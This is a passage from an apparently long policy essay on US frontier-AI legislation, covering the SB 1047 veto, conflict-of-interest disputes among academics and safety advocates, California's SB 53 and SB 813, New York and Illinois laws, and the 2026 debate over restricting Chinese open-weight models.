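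Li's prediction could therefore still come true under SB 53, whose principles she approved, and more easily as computing gets cheaper. It would matter less, though, because SB 53 requires disclosure and does not forbid a university to release its model. Ordinary fine-tuning also does not count as frontier development, because a developer must itself use the 10^26 operations.

### Computing power and models

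Li complained in her op-ed that academics had much less computing power than the big companies, and she feared that they would also lose access to "the proper models and data". CalCompute would ease the shortage of computing power but do little to protect access to models and data.

Any university lab can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few have the chips to run it. A public cluster would solve that problem, but it would not help a researcher examine the internal workings of Claude Fable, because Anthropic keeps the weights private.

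Given computing power, researchers can do some studies without a company's model. For example, they can train their own model to study how training data affects behaviour, and they then have the data and checkpoints that companies usually withhold. But they can train models only up to a certain size, which is too small to answer questions about the most capable ones.

CalCompute would have done little to make up for the loss that academics feared from SB 1047. Academics who study large models need both computers and the models' weights. If companies had stopped publishing the weights of their largest models, researchers would have had a new cluster but fewer models worth running on it.

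The same difficulty affects the plan to use CalCompute for independent safety testing. Researchers could use the cluster to attack an open-weight model's safeguards or to run large automated tests. But to examine a closed model in any depth, they would also need access from its developer, and a surcharge that pays for computers does not entitle them to it.

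## Conflict-of-interest charges on both sides

Without large-scale public computing, academics who want to build big models mostly need private money. In April 2024, Fei-Fei Li complained to the Washington Post that industry focused on "profit-driven" technology. By then she was also starting an AI company, and Goldman (2024) remarked on the contrast in *The ‘godmother’ of AI is getting into the startup game*. After Li publicly opposed SB 1047, supporters of the bill accused her of hiding a commercial interest.

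An accusation of a conflict of interest does more damage to a professor than to a company. Meta's reasons for opposing the bill were well known, but politicians such as Nancy Pelosi had relied on Li as an academic. Opponents of the bill made similar accusations against Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and against the foundations that fund safety research.

### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

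Li co-founded and runs World Labs, which builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes. The company announced $230 million of funding on 13 September 2024, sixteen days before Newsom's veto. Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures led the investment, according to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024). Li had been a scientific partner at Radical since 2023.

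Li had close ties to Andreessen Horowitz. *What's In a World?* (Casado and Wang, 2024), the firm's own account of the investment, says that she approached the firm about World Labs in 2023 and had advised it on AI many times before. Martin Casado was also working part-time in World Labs' offices. He had been "a particularly forceful voice" among the venture capitalists who opposed SB 1047, according to Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*.

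Li's op-ed mentioned none of this. Its author line called Li a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'", and neither that line nor the text named World Labs or any investor. Andreessen Horowitz had sent Wiener its own letter against the bill four days earlier. In The Guardian, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that Li had "parroted" the firm's "misleading talking points" without disclosing that it backed her "billion-dollar" start-up. (World Labs declined to give Reuters its valuation.)

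Li's op-ed did not disclose the investment in her company, but the investment was not a secret. Three months earlier, Goldman had cited a Reuters report naming Andreessen Horowitz and Radical as investors in an article for Fortune, which also published the op-ed. Li had not yet announced the company, which may be why she didn't name it, but she could still have told readers that she was founding an AI company with money from one of the bill's main opponents.

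The charge that Li "parroted" the firm's arguments is harder to justify. Both made similar arguments about kill switches and small companies, but other opponents had been making them for months. Li had also campaigned for academics' access to computing before World Labs existed. Her relationship with Casado gave the firm ample opportunity to influence her, but it doesn't show that the firm did so.

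The bill posed little short-term threat to World Labs itself. To make a covered model, the company would have had to spend more than $100 million on one training run, which was over 43% of the funding it had announced. Andreessen Horowitz claimed in its letter that even early-stage start-ups had training costs that "routinely exceed" $100 million, but it supported this with the total sums that start-ups had raised. Li had a stronger indirect interest because she needed money from Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers and thought the bill would hurt them.

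Li answered a related charge after the veto, when Newsom announced that she would help to lead a working group on AI safeguards. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a Politico article, White and Korte (2024) quote Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, as calling it "ironic" to put the bill's outspoken opponents in charge. Li replied that safeguards needed experts who were building AI, and that if taking part was a conflict of interest for academics and start-up founders, it was also one for the leaders of big technology companies. That is a fair defence of joining the group, but it does not explain why the op-ed left out her company. She does not appear to have addressed that omission publicly.

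Fortune later disclosed more in *Fei-Fei Li*, a profile written after the funding announcement. It names the three lead investors and says that Li was on temporary leave from her professorship while still overseeing Stanford HAI. Some of her critics did not question her motives. Marcus disputed most of the op-ed's arguments but wrote that he was sure she had made them in good faith.

### Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng

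Yann LeCun worked at Meta for twelve years, the last seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He was also a professor at New York University then. Meta published the Llama models and lobbied against SB 1047, so LeCun's employer had a direct interest in the outcome.

LeCun listed both his Meta and university jobs when he signed LAION's second letter to European legislators in 2023, but only the university in the open letter asking Newsom for a veto. His work for Meta was well known, and Fortune (2024) identified him as the company's chief scientist when it reported his opposition to the bill that July. But open letters are partly meant to show who is on each side, and anyone counting the professors on this one would have included a Meta executive. LeCun does not seem to have replied to this criticism.

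LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia and Samsung among the startup's investors. Meta was to remain a partner, and Nvidia has since opposed restrictions on open-weight models, so LeCun's commercial ties still align with opposition to such restrictions.

Andrew Ng's ties are more mixed. The National Association of Corporate Directors' profile *Dr. Andrew Ng* lists him as managing general partner of AI Fund, executive chair of LandingAI, chair of Coursera and an adjunct professor at Stanford. AI Fund invests in new AI companies, which Ng said the bill would harm. In April 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, which had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, according to the Associated Press's *Amazon adds Andrew Ng, a leading voice in artificial intelligence*. Anthropic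 makes closed models and cautiously favoured the amended bill, so it is not obvious which side Ng would have taken if he had cared only about the value of Amazon's stake.

Ng lists these posts in his biographies, but he did not mention AI Fund or Amazon when he celebrated the veto. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) thanked Casado, LeCun, Li and the investor Marc Andreessen, among others. In the same letter he made a conflict-of-interest charge of his own, complaining that talk of speculative risks left room for "lobbying that can enrich a small number of people", but he named no one and gave no evidence.

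### Company money in universities

In his letter, Ng credited Stanford HAI and Li with having "connected with politicians". Like many university institutes, HAI raises some of its money from companies. A gift to an institute is weaker evidence of a conflict than a salary or shares, because the professor who speaks out may never receive any of it. It can still make the institute's leaders reluctant to offend donors, and outsiders can't easily tell when that has happened.

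The AI Alliance has a clearer corporate origin, since IBM and Meta launched it. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the universities that later developed Apertus, were among its first members. When it called for a veto, it wrote on behalf of "members" but did not list those that had agreed, so readers could not tell whether any university had taken part in the decision or whether IBM and Meta had only used the universities' names.

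### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and Hendrycks testified for the bill before a legislative committee on 2 July 2024. Two weeks later, the AI safety company Gray Swan announced its launch. Hendrycks had co-founded the company and held a stake in it.

Brandon Gorrell (2024) argued in the technology publication Pirate Wires that Hendrycks could profit from a market that his own bill would create. The bill required testing and outside audits, and one of Gray Swan's first products, Shade, was a testing tool. Gorrell also claimed that the political arm had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the political arm's lawyer, had said that it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call".

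Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would mostly check whether a company had done what it said it would, much as an accounting firm does, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Gorrell countered that an auditor would need test results, and that Gray Swan could sell developers the tools that produced them.

Gorrell was right that a company can gain from a testing requirement without carrying out the audits. The gain might have been small, because few companies could afford to train a model that the bill covered. But such rules tend to spread, and a company whose co-founder had helped with the first one would have been well placed to sell to those covered by later ones.

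On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company said it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become an auditing business. In November, Fortune (2024) repeated the charge and his response.

Divesting dealt with the conflict from then on, but Hendrycks still owned the stake when he testified. Gray Swan was not yet public, so legislators could hardly have known about it unless he told them. His position on disclosure in early July was therefore not much better than Li's in August. He did more than she did afterwards, though an adviser can give up shares more easily than a chief executive can leave her own company. The political arm kept sponsoring the bill after he divested, which suggests that the money was not its main reason for doing so.

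Hendrycks also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (June 2024) noted this connection. He received a symbolic salary of $1 and no shares, according to SCAI's conference profile *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). Musk endorsed the bill, although it would have applied to xAI if the company trained a large enough model.

### Philanthropic money

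According to Gorrell, the Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism. This movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The foundation has also supported Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley and fellowships that place AI specialists in government offices. The blogger 1a3orn complained that the same foundation had paid for the misuse studies.

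A foundation earns nothing when a bill passes, so its interest differs from Li's or Hendrycks's. But a group whose grants depend on concern about catastrophic risk would find it awkward to conclude that the risk is small. Funders also tend to choose applicants who already share their concerns. A whole field can therefore lean in one direction even if every researcher in it is honest. The same can happen when a company funds professors who favor open models.

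Open Philanthropy published a list of its grants, so anyone who thought to look could find these connections. But a legislator who read five reports on biological risk would not have seen that one foundation had paid for several of them.

The accusations later became harsher. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, and OpenAI alleged that some safety groups were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The groups, many of which wanted to regulate OpenAI, called the allegations an attempt to intimidate critics.

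### Do closed developers gain?

Some opponents of SB 1047 suspected that rules on open models help the companies that sell closed ones. Fortune reported in July 2024 that they thought the bill could concentrate power in "a few deep-pocketed tech behemoths". Andreessen Horowitz added that large companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

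This is plausible as a prediction about the bill's effects. A company that publishes weights can't monitor users or cut them off, so the same duty of care is harder for it to meet than for a closed developer. If Meta had stopped publishing large models, some of Llama's users would presumably have become paying customers of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The charge that the bill served sellers of closed models does not explain well why people supported it. OpenAI and Google, two of the largest such sellers, fought the bill, and Anthropic gave it cautious support only after securing amendments that weakened it. These companies might still have gained from the bill, since a company may oppose a law because of its costs even if the law would hurt its rivals more. But their positions make it unlikely that closed developers were behind the bill. The four professors who called the bill "the bare minimum"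 also had no obvious reason to want Meta's customers to move to OpenAI.

### How much an interest should count

An interest matters when readers have to take someone's word for something. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a bill will or will not damage research. An independent expert would warn of damage 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, the reader should think damage this likely:

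0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 80%

Now suppose the expert has a stake in defeating the bill and would give the warning 95% of the time if the danger were real and 70% of the time if it were not:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

The percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. The second warning is weaker evidence than the first because the expert would probably have given it anyway. It is still some evidence, and the stake is never evidence that the bill is harmless. Non-disclosure does damage because a reader who doesn't know about the stake will end up at 80% when 58% would be reasonable.

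A conflict of interest doesn't affect whether a claim is right when readers can check it for themselves. Li misread the thresholds in SB 1047, and the MIT exercises on biological weapons lacked a group that used only a search engine. Those were flaws regardless of Li's ties to investors or who paid for the exercises. But readers couldn't check Li's prediction that academic AI would suffer by reading the bill, so they had more reason to ask what she stood to gain.

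People often move from one kind of claim to the other. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) argues that the industry did not want to be liable for harm and, because insiders could not say so, "they make other arguments instead". That may well describe some companies' motives. But one of those other arguments was that developers would hesitate to publish weights if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. This concern was still reasonable after the final amendments.

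People's interests also don't reliably predict what they will say. Hemmadi (2024) reports in *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises US$230M* that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the four professors who wrote in favour of the bill, was an investor in World Labs. By the reasoning above, his investment gives his support slightly more weight, though outsiders don't know how much he invested.

### Journals, op-eds and open letters

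Scientific journals handle conflicts of interest by asking every author the same questions. Many medical journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which authors list grants, consulting fees, shares and relevant unpaid positions, mostly from the previous 36 months. The committee treats deliberate omissions as misconduct. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, also requires authors to declare their funding and competing interests. These rules do not stop people with competing interests from publishing, and they do not require editors to decide whether an interest has influenced anyone.

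The medical journals' rules would have required Li to declare World Labs and its funding, and Hendrycks to declare his shares in Gray Swan even before the company was public.

Op-eds have no common standard for disclosing conflicts of interest. Many publications ask contributors about their interests, but the editor decides what to print. Fortune's notice below Li's piece said only that the opinions were the author's own. Open letters usually have no editor, and signatories choose how to describe themselves, so LeCun could appear as a Meta scientist in one letter and only as a professor in another.

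Some writers disclose more than they have to. In signing his reply to Li, Marcus listed his former professorship, the company he had sold to Uber and his book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, so readers could see that he was publicly known as a critic of the industry. Andreessen Horowitz described its AI investments at the start of its letter, though it presented them as a source of "keen insight" rather than a reason for caution.

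Even the journals' rules would leave some of the interests in this dispute undisclosed, because they mainly cover money and formal positions. A professor who has spent years studying Llama has a lot to lose if Meta stops publishing it, and one who has long warned of catastrophe would be embarrassed to be wrong, but neither would normally have to declare this.

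## From the SB 1047 veto to the transparency law SB 53

On 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two others to advise California on AI safeguards. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. Li's group supplied much of the reasoning behind the new law, but legislators ignored some of the advice that mattered most to university researchers.

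### The working group

Li's co-leads were Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, described their task as assessing what frontier models could do, so that policymakers could define "practical guardrails". The task did not include drafting a bill.

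*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, published on 17 June, took no position on any particular legislation.

Several people involved in the report had taken sides on SB 1047 in 2024. Joseph Gonzalez, who had warned that the bill would kill open-source development, was a senior adviser. Ion Stoica, who had signed the open letter asking for a veto, reviewed a draft. So did Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, two of the bill's best-known academic supporters, who had called it the bare minimum.

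### What the group recommended

Bommasani and colleagues supported part of each side's position on evidence. They told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but did not want governments to wait for harm to occur. They wrote that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do, and they accepted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence.

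One comparison was with tobacco companies, which had privately confirmed that smoking was dangerous while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Some commenters thought this unfair to AI companies, many of which publish safety reports voluntarily. The final report denied suggesting that the two industries had the same motives.

Bommasani and colleagues also added newer evidence of danger to the final version. For example, OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI based that judgement on its own tests, and the laboratory trial that summer did not find that AI helped novices complete the core tasks.

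Bommasani and colleagues mainly recommended disclosure. A 2024 index had scored 14 major developers on transparency, with averages of 47% on risks, 31% on safeguards and only 15% on how people used their models after release. The group also wanted outsiders to test models, since developers can disclose only what they know, and wanted testers to have the legal safe harbour that researchers had requested in March 2024. They favoured protecting employees who report dangerous conduct, even if the conduct breaks no law. Under their proposal, developers would have to report a narrow set of serious incidents, and users could report them voluntarily.

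They advised against basing thresholds on ordinary measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model. They thought that training compute should serve at most as a first filter, and that test results and actual use were more promising measures of risk but harder to apply.

Bommasani and colleagues gave open models little more than a paragraph. They wrote that open models help science and competition but may be easier to misuse, and that developers of open-weight models tend to disclose more. They described the EU's partial exemption without recommending one for California, and left the governance of open and closed models for further inquiry.

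The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report* criticized the draft for discussing open source only as a form of transparency and neglecting its other benefits. The final report discussed openness at greater length, but still under the heading of transparency. The professors had opposed SB 1047 mainly because they feared losing open models, yet the group led by one of them did not say how a law should avoid that, an omission that probably made agreement easier.

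### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, differs from the final SB 1047 in most of its main provisions:

| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed, with a public report by the day of release |
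| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controlled | Dropped |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Large developers must follow their own published framework |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped; large developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Safety plan | Published with redactions | Kept for large developers |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
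| Risks from the developer's own use | Tests before most uses | Large developers send the state summaries, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Kept |
| Customer checks by large computing clusters | Required | Dropped |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

SB 53 also kept the plan for CalCompute, created a way for the public to report incidents, and barred cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

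Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) understates the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 when it calls SB 1047 "a stricter version of the new law". SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing some models, while SB 53 leaves the decision to the developer and requires it to explain that decision. SB 1047 would also have allowed much larger fines. A company that had spent $1 billion on computing for a model would have risked up to $100 million for a first violation. Under SB 53, the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

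For open-weight models, SB 53 drops most of what academics objected to in SB 1047. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so the developer must issue a report, but it need not be able to shut down copies of the model. It must describe its security practices only for "unreleased" weights. The state cannot sue the developer under this law just because someone else fine-tuned the model and caused harm. Ordinary negligence law still applies and could lead a cautious company to withhold its weights, but SB 53 adds little reason to do so.

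SB 53 also settles a dispute over the baseline for assessing catastrophic risk. A developer may disregard information its model provides if that information is also publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model". It therefore can't discount a dangerous answer just because a rival's open-weight model already gives the same one.

### Which recommendations became law

| Recommendation | In SB 53? |
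|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices, security and testing | Yes, mainly for large developers |
| Disclose where training data comes from | No |
| Disclose how people use models after release | No |
| Expand outside evaluation | Only disclosure of how far developers use it |
| Give outside researchers a safe harbour | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for employees who handle the relevant risks |
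| Collect incident reports from developers and the public | Yes |
| Avoid relying on compute or company size | No |
| Keep thresholds under review | Yes, every year from 2027 |

The missing safe harbour is probably the biggest disappointment for universities. It would have helped academics who test closed models, and it would not have restricted any release.

Legislators also based the law on compute and revenue, the two measures about which the group had the most reservations. Bommasani and colleagues listed DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, but training its underlying model took only about a thirtieth of the compute in SB 53's threshold. In the law's defence, the legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, and the group had accepted that a revenue test could suit that aim. Legislators also acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one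 day need further legislation.

The group had more influence on the annual review. It had advised legislators to consider how early a developer can know that a threshold applies, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. California's Department of Technology must now consider nearly the same three points when it recommends changes, which only the legislature can make. The department must also take account of views from academics and the open-source community.

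### Who changed position

Li may have accepted SB 53's principles without changing her mind about SB 1047. The new law imposed no shutdown duty and no new liability for other people's modifications, both of which had been among her main complaints about SB 1047. It kept the earlier bill's compute threshold, which she had criticised, and it also doesn't address bias or deepfakes, an omission she had called "most alarming" in SB 1047. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, her statement with the other co-leads endorsed the law's transparency and its principle of "trust but verify".

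In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 selected models by cost and computing power and so might miss dangerous small ones. SB 53 misses them too, so its lighter duties seem to explain his signature better than any improvement in the threshold.

Some of SB 1047's supporters later backed a weaker law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists among its sponsors Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, and Encode, a youth-led group that had campaigned for it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed SB 1047, also opposed SB 53, according to a newsletter from Project Liberty.

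### The letter for SB 813

A second California bill, SB 813, drew support from both sides in 2025. It would have set up a voluntary scheme in which private bodies approved by the attorney general certified AI models, and developers of certified models would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

Fathom, the non-profit that co-sponsored SB 813, published *The Merits of SB 813*, an open letter supporting the bill, dated 17 April 2025. Of its 21 signatories, 16 gave a university affiliation. The signatories argued that technology changes too fast for traditional agencies, so independent experts should write the standards and developers who meet them should receive legal protection.

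Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig signed the letter eight months after telling Newsom that companies could not be trusted to take precautions voluntarily. Immunity would have weakened the accountability they had demanded then, though they could reply that an incentive backed by outside experts is better than a company's promise. The letter also said that many signatories thought more had to be done. Neither this letter nor their letter on SB 1047 mentioned open-weight models.

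Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that some signatories of the letter had opposed SB 1047 or stayed out of the debate over it. It named one opponent, Samuel Hammond, who works at a think tank. Li, Ng, LeCun and Stoica did not sign, so the letter is better evidence that supporters of SB 1047 would accept a weaker bill than that its academic opponents had changed their minds.

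The bill Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 no longer included the immunity. It only directed a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Audits remain voluntary. Universities and other academic institutions can apply to become verifiers. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

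### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, says the bill was cut back under pressure from the technology industry, though its sponsors wanted stronger rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, as a substantial overhaul that closely follows SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

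The original act exempted universities for academic research, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed the exemption that December. It is unclear whether the exemption survived the March rewrite. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York adopted California's definition of covered models and replaced much of its text with California's, which contains no such exemption. But lawmakers also kept several of their own provisions. A New York university planning a covered model would need to check the final wording before relying on the exemption. Even the original exemption covered only academic research, which might not have included releasing a model publicly.

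Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so ordinary academic fine-tuning should again fall far below the thresholds. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Illinois law goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditors check whether developers comply with the law, not whether a model is safe to release.

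### Disclosure before restrictions

For anyone who supported SB 1047 because it could stop a dangerous release, SB 53 is a poor substitute. A large developer must follow a safety framework, but it writes the framework itself and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may publish the summary of a model's risks on the same day as the weights, too late for an outside expert to object.

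Bommasani and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledged that some scholars fear "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. They answered that published information lets journalists, academics and governments hold companies to account if someone has a plan for using it and outsiders can verify it. Governments also need to know what developers are doing before they can write good rules.

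Later events partly support this reply. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53, and in September 2026 California told a state agency to set criteria for outside verifiers, though companies need not hire one. Starting with disclosure is reasonable for closed models, because a regulator that learns of a danger can still act on it. It is much riskier for open weights, because nobody can recall them if the report published on release day reveals a serious danger.

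## The 2026 dispute over restricting Chinese open-weight models

SB 53 and the laws based on it in New York and Illinois cover models based on the computing used to train them, regardless of who trained them. In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington considered restricting models by country of origin instead. Under such a rule, a Chinese model small enough to run on a phone could be restricted while a far more capable American one stayed available. The threshold of 10^26 operations affected few university labs, but a rule based on origin could have affected any lab that used Qwen.

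### From the June order to Kimi K3

The first major restriction of 2026 applied to an American company's closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Fable was back in use by July. The order treated using a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. Such a rule is awkward for universities, because many of their computer science graduate students are foreign nationals.

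Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, wrote on 12 July that open-source AI faced its most serious test yet (*6 months to live for open models*, 2026). Earlier campaigns against it had been mostly talk, he argued, but the government had now acted against comparable closed models, and he thought open models might be next.

Four days later Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and on 27 July it published the weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "Open source is not open season on American IP." Moonshot denied the accusation, and Lambert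 thought the dates made it unlikely that Fable 5 was involved.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs by 20 July that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. Officials were now also discussing emergency powers over commercial transactions, warning letters from financial regulators, and what Just Security calls the "puzzling idea" of applying export controls to imports. Another proposal from 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

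### The company letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The companies argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and did not mention China.

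No university signed the letter, though its signatories named universities among those who benefit from open weights and asked for more computing for researchers. A few research non-profits did sign, including EleutherAI. Nearly 200 start-ups made a separate appeal that dealt with Chinese models directly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that they warned a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic.

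Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, he wrote, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted three other things:

- tighter controls on selling chips to China
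- action against industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccination campaign takes years.

Critics doubted that this amounted to support for open models. The headline of Masnick (2026) begins "Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models" and continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. The report and Anthropic's public statement could both be true, since a company can oppose a general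 ban on open weights and still want measures against Chinese developers. The reported lobbying is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's signature.

The most important detail for universities in Amodei's reply is that he welcomed industry proposals to test only the most capable models and exempt those from start-ups and academia. That would protect the models universities make but not their access to models they download, a gap the amendments to SB 1047 had also left. If American law made testing a condition of access and Moonshot refused to submit its next model, professors would lose access to that model along with everyone else.

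### What Washington had restricted by December

In August the White House completed a framework under which companies may submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework is voluntary and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. American open-weight models were therefore exempt, as were Chinese ones for the time being. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that a cooperative scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption might even help Chinese companies.

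Outsiders had to rely on such accounts because the White House did not plan to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system and wrote that it was unclear which models it covered.

By early December there was no general ban on using Chinese open-weight models. The measures that existed or were pending were much narrower:

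| Measure | Status | Direct effect on a university lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek's AI in the 2026 defence act | Law | Little, since it applies mainly to government |
| Ban on models from ten named Chinese companies in the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Proposed | Possible for defence-funded work, depending on the guidance |
| China FIREWALL Act, a ban on federal use | Introduced on 1 October | Little, unless the lab supplies software to the government |
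| Licences for advanced chips in some overseas data centres | In force since 19 November | None, but new Chinese models may come later |

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* describes the law already in force. Zhou describes the two bills in an October survey and notes that the FIREWALL Act would also stop agencies from buying software built on restricted models. The act has an exception for security research.

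The Senate bill would have the Defense Department also ban "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. It is hard to say where such a model comes from. The versions of Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1 started as American models and would probably now count as Chinese. Nvidia, an American company, publishes a compressed version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and that version would probably count as Chinese too. A lab can estimate how much compute it used, but it may not know all the models that a model it found on Hugging Face was derived from.

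### The academic response

Academics were less prominent in this dispute than they had been in 2024. The main American university associations do not appear to have taken a public position on a ban, and there was no counterpart to the University of California statement against SB 1047. One reason may be that the administration never published a proposal to oppose. Companies had also organised quickly and were already making the case for research.

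Stanford HAI gave the fullest institutional response. James Landay agreed with the instinct behind the company letter, but wanted models to be open source and not merely downloadable. Unlike the companies, he also drew a lesson from the June order, which was that governments can use access to closed models as leverage in a trade dispute and harm the people who rely on them. In response to the argument based on a model's country of origin, he said that it would matter less "whose flag is on the release" if the model were fully open, because anyone could inspect it. But by his own account, almost no American or Chinese laboratory is close to that standard, so his answer does not settle what to do about Kimi K3.

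Lambert shares the hawks' concern about Chinese leadership in open models, but his ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project proposes a different remedy. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* argues that the United States should rebuild its research by making leading open models at home. This would give universities an alternative to Qwen without forbidding them to use it. Lambert calls the project a community movement rather than a fundraising effort. He was also involved in the dispute himself, since his publication, Interconnects AI, signed the companies' July letter.

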